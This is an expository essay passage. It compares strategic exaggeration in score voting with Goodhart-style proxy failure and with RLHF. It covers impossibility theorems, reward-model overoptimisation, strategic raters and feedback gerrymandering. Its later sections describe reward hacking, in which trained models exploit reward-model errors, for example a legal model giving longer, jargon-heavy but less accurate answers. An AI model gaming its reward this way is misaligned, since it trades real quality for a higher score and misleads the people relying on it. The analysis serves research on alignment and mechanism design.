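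*Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (Lee 2013) improves the growth rate to m^(−2/3) and allows ties. Lee's rule elects a random voter's favourite half the time and otherwise picks from the top ∛m candidates on a random ballot. Lee describes the rate as the best possible, but the proof he relies on covers only rules that use rankings alone. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen extend it to rules that consult one random ballot. A rule that combined several voters' grades might still do better.

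These are worst cases, and an ordinary election could turn out much better. Even so, few electorates would accept a rule that keeps ballots honest but sometimes elects a candidate most voters dislike.

### Efficiency without payments

With two candidates, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen find no conflict between honesty and welfare, because majority rule achieves a ratio of 1. This follows from their scaling everyone's utilities to the same range. If people's stakes can differ, honesty and welfare conflict even with two candidates.

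Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, prove this for any number of voters and options from two upwards. They ask a rule to meet two conditions:

- **Ex ante Pareto efficiency.** Before people learn their own preferences, no other rule would give somebody a higher expected payoff without giving anyone a lower one.
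- **Bayesian incentive compatibility.** Each person does best on average by reporting honestly, given her beliefs about the others and assuming that they are honest too.

Only a dictatorship, which always picks one particular person's favourite, meets both.

The example of the three voters shows why efficiency requires information about intensity. Suppose they know that two of them will gain 10 units from A and one will lose 100, but not which one. A wins under majority rule, so each voter has an expected loss of about 27 units. All three would rather agree in advance to a rule that accounts for how much each voter stands to gain or lose, and so elects B.

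Kikuchi and Koriyama first show that every efficient rule maximises a weighted sum of people's payoffs, much as in Harsanyi's theorem. Unless one person has all the weight, somebody has a positive weight of no more than half. If she reports the highest possible payoff for her best option and the lowest for her worst, she never does worse than she would by reporting honestly, and sometimes does better. Her true payoffs usually aren't that extreme, so she has a reason to exaggerate.

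The proof assumes that payoffs vary continuously between 0 and 1 and that every combination of payoffs is possible, so even a small exaggeration has some chance of changing the result. It allows preferences to be correlated, as voters' preferences usually are. Kikuchi and Koriyama require a weaker form of honesty than Gibbard's theorem does, since honesty only has to be a voter's best strategy on average. But they also require efficiency, and the two requirements still conflict.

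In earlier work, they found a similar problem among groups, such as states or parties, that cast weighted votes between two options. Each group does best by putting all its weight on the option that most of its members prefer. When every group does this, all can end up worse off than if each had divided its weight. An agreement to divide the weight would help everyone, but each group would have a reason to break it.

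The theorem still allows grades to improve an honest rule. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a 2017 result by Kim, who found a rule that is honest in their sense and produces more total utility than any rule based on rankings, though it can't be fully efficient.

Charging voters is a way around the theorem. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a voter who changes the result pays the amount the others lose as a result. If the three voters' stakes are in dollars, the third changes the winner from A to B and pays $20, the combined loss of the other two. Claiming a stake of $1,000 would not change his payment, and a voter with only $15 at stake would lose $5 by exaggerating enough to win. As Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note, the mechanism maximises total utility exactly, provided that everyone's utility can be measured in money. Like quadratic voting, it is open to collusion. If two voters both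 claim enormous stakes in B, B would still win without either one of them, so neither pays anything.

A planner who can't use payments can limit exaggeration by linking many decisions. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a 2007 theorem by Jackson and Sonnenschein showing that linking independent copies of the same problem can come close to any efficient rule. If people typically care strongly about one issue in five, for example, each voter could claim strong feelings on exactly 20 issues out of 100. Using a claim on an issue she cared little about would leave her with fewer for the issues she cared about more. This method requires many similar decisions and a planner who knows how often people care strongly. It might suit a committee that meets every week, but a country that elects a president every four or five years has too few decisions to link.

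## Comparison with proxy failure in optimisation

Score voting chooses an option by maximising a measure that only approximates what people want. Schools do the same with test scores, and AI developers with predictions of how people would rate an answer. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth calls it "proxy failure" when maximising such a measure leads to bad outcomes. Exaggeration on a score ballot resembles some kinds of proxy failure much more than others.

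### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, imagine a regulator who can't observe her goal and selects on a metric instead. In score voting, the regulator is whoever designs the election, the goal is a high total utility and the metric is the point total. They distinguish four types of failure:

- Regressional: the metric is the goal plus random error, so the options that score highest tend to have lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
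- Extremal: the metric follows the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind is stronger than the gauge's makers planned for.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between metric and goal. A teacher who changes her pupils' marks hasn't taught them anything.
- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, cause the link to break, often because they know how the regulator will use the metric.

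Score voting can suffer from all four types of failure. Voters make random errors when they grade, which is the regressional type. The scale also has a limit, like the wind gauge, so in the election with three voters, the one with 100 units at stake showed the same 10-point gap as those with 10 units at stake. This is only partly extremal, because Manheim and Garrabrant describe a selection process that pushes cases into the extreme region, and this voter's stakes were already extreme before anyone counted a ballot.

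The French experiments with scale labels illustrate the causal type. An official who adds −1 to the scale raises minor candidates' grades without making anyone like them more.

Exaggeration fits the adversarial type best. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this type in two. In a "Cobra effect", the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward tied to the metric, as in the story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The Texarkana contractors, whose pay depended on test scores, are similar. In "adversarial misalignment", which Manheim and Garrabrant link to Campbell's law, people already have their own goals and exploit the way the regulator will use the metric. A voter who exaggerates fits this second kind, because nobody pays her for her grades and she cared who won before she saw the ballot.

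Even so, voters are unusual adversaries, because the designer's goal is built from their own utilities. In the 55/45 election, total utility ranks B first, A second and C third. The 55 voters who prefer A rank B second and C third, so they disagree with this order only about A and B. The other 45 rank C first, B second and A last, so they agree with it only that B is better than A. The voters whose exaggeration defeats B are therefore closer to the designer's ordering than the 45 who prefer B to A, but they give no weight to how much those 45 dislike A.

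*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category. I think that is right here, since the category groups a voter who legally gives a rival 0 with a contractor who teaches the answers to a test. The essay also suggests that the regressional type has little to do with Goodhart's original law. Random error doesn't depend on anyone reacting to a target, and it is the easiest of the four types to deal with in a large election.

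### Noise and shared bias

Suppose each voter's grade is her true evaluation plus a random error, typically about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If the errors are independent, the typical error in a candidate's average grade from n voters is 3/√n points, which is 0.03 points with 10,000 voters. Now suppose every voter also grades one candidate 0.2 points too high, perhaps because of where his name appears on the ballot.

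| Voters | Typical error from noise | Error from shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 225 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.20 |

Adding voters reduces noise but not a bias that voters share. In a committee of nine, the noise is five times as large as the bias. With 10,000 voters, the bias is nearly seven times as large as the noise, and a candidate who benefits from it would win about 99% of the time against a rival who is really 0.1 points better.

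Picking the highest total makes noise slightly worse, because the winner is likely to have been lucky. If nine committee members grade ten equally good candidates, the winner's average will be about 1.5 points too high. With 10,000 voters, it will be less than 0.05 points too high. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional errors are the easiest to overcome, using Bayesian statistics, which here would mean marking high averages down towards the mean. But if every candidate's grades are equally noisy, this adjustment corrects expectations of the winner without changing who wins.

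A bias matters only if it affects some candidates more than others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about AI training, where adding a constant to every option's score does not change the ranking. The French labels mattered because they helped some candidates more than others.

The ends of the scale can also turn random error into bias. A voter whose honest score for a candidate is 10 can only err downwards, and one whose honest score is 0 can only err upwards. Random mistakes therefore lower the scores of the most popular candidates and raise those of the least popular, however many people vote.

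People who rate AI systems show a similar problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for raters who had scored the same or similar material more than once. One person rated an exchange where a user writes "Hello" and the AI offers to help at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Inconsistent raters can also differ systematically from consistent ones, so averaging over more raters would not remove their effect. In one dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were from 0 to 100, the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests.

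This shows that unreliable raters can lean in one direction, so a bigger sample of such raters would not remove the bias. It doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether removing the others produces a better AI model.

Exaggeration also behaves like bias, because voters who read the same polls exaggerate their grades for the same candidates. In the 55/45 election, exaggeration lowers B's average grade from 7.55 to 4.5, and the drop would be the same with 55 million and 45 million voters.

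### Maximising an incomplete proxy

A measure can also fail because it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this case by representing the state of the world as a list of features, such as how much happiness and beauty it contains. True utility rises with every feature, but the proxy counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature has a lower bound.

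Neth illustrates the model with happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y and the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can go below 0, and any combination is possible as long as 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Suppose the world starts with 3 of each and a planner maximises happiness, using up spare resources before cutting into beauty:

| | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
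| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Back to the starting utility | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Optimising the proxy works well at first, and utility almost reaches its maximum of 6.64. The results then worsen quickly, and gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness reduces beauty by 2 units.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximising an incomplete proxy in this model drives every omitted feature to its lower bound. If an omitted feature were above its bound, the planner could lower it a little and spend the resources on a feature the proxy counts. The proxy would rise, so it couldn't have been at its maximum.

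To show that this is harmful, they add a condition called Compactness. Roughly, it requires that moving far enough in any direction either exhausts the available resources or takes utility below a given level. They prove that under this condition, maximising any incomplete proxy can push utility below any level you name, if the lower bound of some omitted feature is low enough. If beauty could fall to −10 in the example, true utility would end at about −5.7.

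Neth argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the lower bounds may not be low. If the world starts with 2 of each feature, the planner raises true utility from 4 to 4.25 despite ignoring beauty. Compactness is also too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Transforming x + y to lie between 0 and 1 violates the condition, but the planner still reaches the same bad outcome.

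Neth proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in the best possible state, so maximising the proxy can't produce that state. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The example meets Actual Balance if it starts at 3 and 3, but not if it starts at 2 and 2.

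Actual Balance is close to assuming the conclusion, since it is the assumption that losing the omitted feature would be worse than the status quo. But it does identify what to check before trusting a proxy. Neth also notes that the results describe only the long run and leave out strategic interaction, the main source of trouble in score voting.

The claim that maximising a proxy eventually reduces the real goal needs some assumption to support it. *The reverse Goodhart problem* distinguishes this claim from the trivially true one that maximising a proxy can't beat maximising the real goal, which people often confuse with it. For instance, someone who cares about average welfare but maximises the welfare of the worst-off person may find that the average keeps rising too.

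In an election, the welfare of people who can't vote, such as children, is the closest thing to an omitted feature. Suppose a planner could choose any policy and maximised voters' point totals. If voters cared nothing for children, the model predicts that children would end up with as little as the lower bounds allowed. An electorate choosing among three candidates has far less scope for such trade-offs, and most voters care about children.

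### Where exaggeration stops

The planner in Neth's example can keep trading beauty for happiness until there is no beauty left. A voter reaches a limit much sooner, because once one of A's supporters has lowered B from 8 to 0, she can do nothing more with her ballot. Even a fully strategic ballot, which is an approval ballot, still carries some information about intensity.

The harm can also stop growing before every voter exaggerates. In the 55/45 election, if the 45 who prefer B to A rate sincerely, 26 exaggerating A supporters are enough to elect A. If the other 29 also exaggerate, A wins by more, but total utility does not fall further.

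El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, help explain why the limits of the scale matter. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on how often the goal and the measure differ by a very large amount. On a scale from 0 to 10, no voter can misstate a normalised evaluation by more than 10 points, whereas Smith's honest utility voting sets no such limit.

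Limiting the scale on each ballot prevents one voter from ruining the election, but many voters can still do so together. In the earlier example with three camps, strategic voters elected a candidate whom 97 of 100 voters thought nearly as bad as their least favourite.

In typical proxy failure, the proxy rises while the real goal suffers. Exaggerated ratings can lower both. In the 55/45 election, the winning total falls from 755 to 550 along with total utility, because A's supporters exaggerate to change who wins rather than to raise the winning total. An official who watched only that total would therefore see a decline.

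Voters also hold the values that the grades represent. A's victory lowers the electorate's total utility, but more than half the voters wanted A to win. A happiness-maximising planner, by contrast, could end up in a state that nobody prefers to the starting point.

Opposing exaggerations can also cancel, but only if both sides have similar numbers of voters and similar room on the scale. A's supporters take 440 points from B by lowering their grades from 8 to 0. B's supporters can add only 135, less than a third of that loss, because there are fewer of them and they had already given B a 7.

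### When the search does the damage

AI developers often use proxies based on honest human opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted rewards. Even if all the raters are sincere, the reward model makes mistakes, and training steers the language model towards answers that exploit those mistakes.

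*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers:

| | How often the model gives it | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 49% | 0.9 |
| Second answer | 49% | 0.6 |
| Third answer | 2% | 0.4 |

The reward is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature. If the third answer scores more than 0.75 above the first on that feature, it gets a higher reward even though it is worse. This mistake hardly matters while the model gives the third answer only 2% of the time, and the average quality of its answers is about 0.74. But if training fully maximises the reward, the model gives the third answer every time and the average quality falls to 0.4. Quality falls because optimisation makes a rare error common, not because anyone has exaggerated a rating.

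In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true reward first rose and then declined as they optimised harder against a reward model. They suggest that answer length could cause this kind of failure. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

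*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar failure in a legal reasoning model. On 320 test questions, training reduced the share of correct answers by 43 percentage points. It turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into right ones. The answers also became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test set, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% over the first three checkpoints as the proxy reward rose.

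True quality can rise and then fall as a proxy is optimised, but it can also keep improving, fall immediately, or fall and then recover, according to work by Khalaf and colleagues described in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) nevertheless finds over-optimisation across different training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less.

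More data allows a longer search. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rough formula for the improvement that developers can achieve:

improvement ∝ √min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of human comparisons and K measures how far the search moves a model away from its usual answers. Once K exceeds about log M, the data can't support any more improvement, and further search risks exploiting errors. In the experiments, a large reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best true reward closely fitted the predicted √log M. More data helps slowly, because going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40%.

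Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy comparisons, in which about a third of the choices differed from the large model's preferences. The results followed the same pattern slightly less closely. As in a large election, independent errors were not the main obstacle.

An election involves little search by their measure, K. If a system writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, K is log N − (N − 1)/N. K is about 0.4 for the best of three answers, 1.4 for the best of ten, and 8 for the best of 8,192, the largest number in their experiments. Choosing among three candidates is therefore unlikely to turn up a rare error in the voters' grades.

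This comparison treats candidates as random draws, but parties choose whom to nominate, and under score voting they would look for people who get high scores. Over many elections, that search could favour candidates who are good at winning high scores rather than at governing. It would still be slow, since a party can't try out thousands of candidates in a short time.

### Human ratings in AI training

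Strategic grading and search can occur together when the people who rate an AI model's answers care how it will behave. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: applying the designers' standards, providing evidence about some fact, and deciding as representatives of the public. Raters resemble voters only in the third role. A contractor checking answers against a company's guidelines usually has little reason to exaggerate, while a member of the public whose ratings will shape how an AI model discusses abortion may have a strong one.

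Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example of strategic rating in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. An evaluator thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If she rates it honestly, the average is 5. If she gives it 0, the average is 4, closer to the 3 she thinks it deserves. She would need to give −3 to bring the average down to 3, but the scale stops at 0.

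The others can respond by each raising their rating from 6 to 9, which brings the average back up to 6. The first evaluator cannot lower it any further. All three ratings are now wrong, but the average is what the two-person majority wanted.

The median would avoid this, because it is 6 whether the first evaluator reports 3 or 0. Conitzer and colleagues note that misreporting never helps under the median if each evaluator only wants the result to be close to her own rating. But developers use ratings to choose between answers, and an evaluator who cares which answer wins can still gain by exaggerating, as voters can under majority judgment.

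Raters who only compare pairs of answers can exaggerate too. The usual statistical model assumes that people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger. If one answer is better by 1 unit, for example, a sincere rater picks it about 73% of the time. A rater who picks it every time will seem to have a much stronger preference. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that when raters differ in ways the model leaves out, standard training combines their comparisons much like a Borda count, which gives raters another reason to misreport.

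Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how much harm this could do. In one of their examples, two raters judge answers by two qualities. The first rater cares only about the first quality and the second rater only about the second:

| | First quality | Second quality | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
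| Answer b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, training selects answer a. But suppose the first rater pretends to dislike the second quality as much as the second rater likes it. Their opinions of that quality cancel out, so only the first quality counts and training selects b. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5. Unlike a score voter who exaggerates, the first rater has invented an opinion about something she doesn't care about.

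Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, one strategic rater can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad, even though their model limits the strength of the preferences she can report. They also show that with k raters, any method that never rewards misreporting can in the worst case achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, or 10% with ten raters. Their proof turns the training problem into an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which is related to the theorem by Gibbard discussed earlier.

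Their own method avoids this limit by accepting a small incentive to misreport. It estimates how much each rater values each quality, takes the median across raters for each quality, and then chooses cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. The most a rater can gain by misreporting is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. With enough raters and enough comparisons from each, the result approaches the best possible one.

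This guarantee requires that the qualities can vary independently, so that a model could be as brief as anyone likes without being less thorough. The example doesn't meet this requirement if a and b are the only possible answers, and many real choices involve similar trade-offs. The results are also theoretical and show what strategic raters could do rather than how often they do it.

Payments are another option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes training methods based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, and older schemes that can use payments to elicit honest opinions even when nobody can check the answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that are harder to manipulate, or asking raters for more detailed information. The extra detail would help sincere raters express themselves, but it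 could also give strategic raters more to exaggerate.

If strategic raters do distort a reward model, training with it can make the damage worse. The training can lead towards answers that no rater saw, including ones the strategic raters themselves would dislike, whereas a distorted vote count can only elect a candidate on the ballot.

Even honest ratings can mislead if someone else decides who rates what. Liu, Guo and Conitzer call this feedback gerrymandering in their 2026 paper of the same name. Suppose Alice tends to find health answers unsafe and Bob tends to find political answers unsafe. An organiser who wants a cautious model can give Alice the health answers and Bob the political ones. Both tell the truth and do the same amount of work, but the assignment makes the answers look more dangerous.

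Liu and colleagues tested this with existing ratings of AI conversations. In one test, 104 people each rated three answers. The trained model flagged about 16% of new answers as unsafe when the organiser assigned raters without looking at their past judgements, and 72% when the organiser used those judgements to choose raters who were likely to object. The effect was much smaller in a second test, where the share rose from 0% to 5%. Score voting avoids this problem because every voter can grade every candidate, but no one has time to rate every answer an AI model might give. In a separate experiment with ratings of road hazards in videos, Liu and colleagues reduced the organiser's influence by fixing some assignments in advance with a rule that ignored past judgements.
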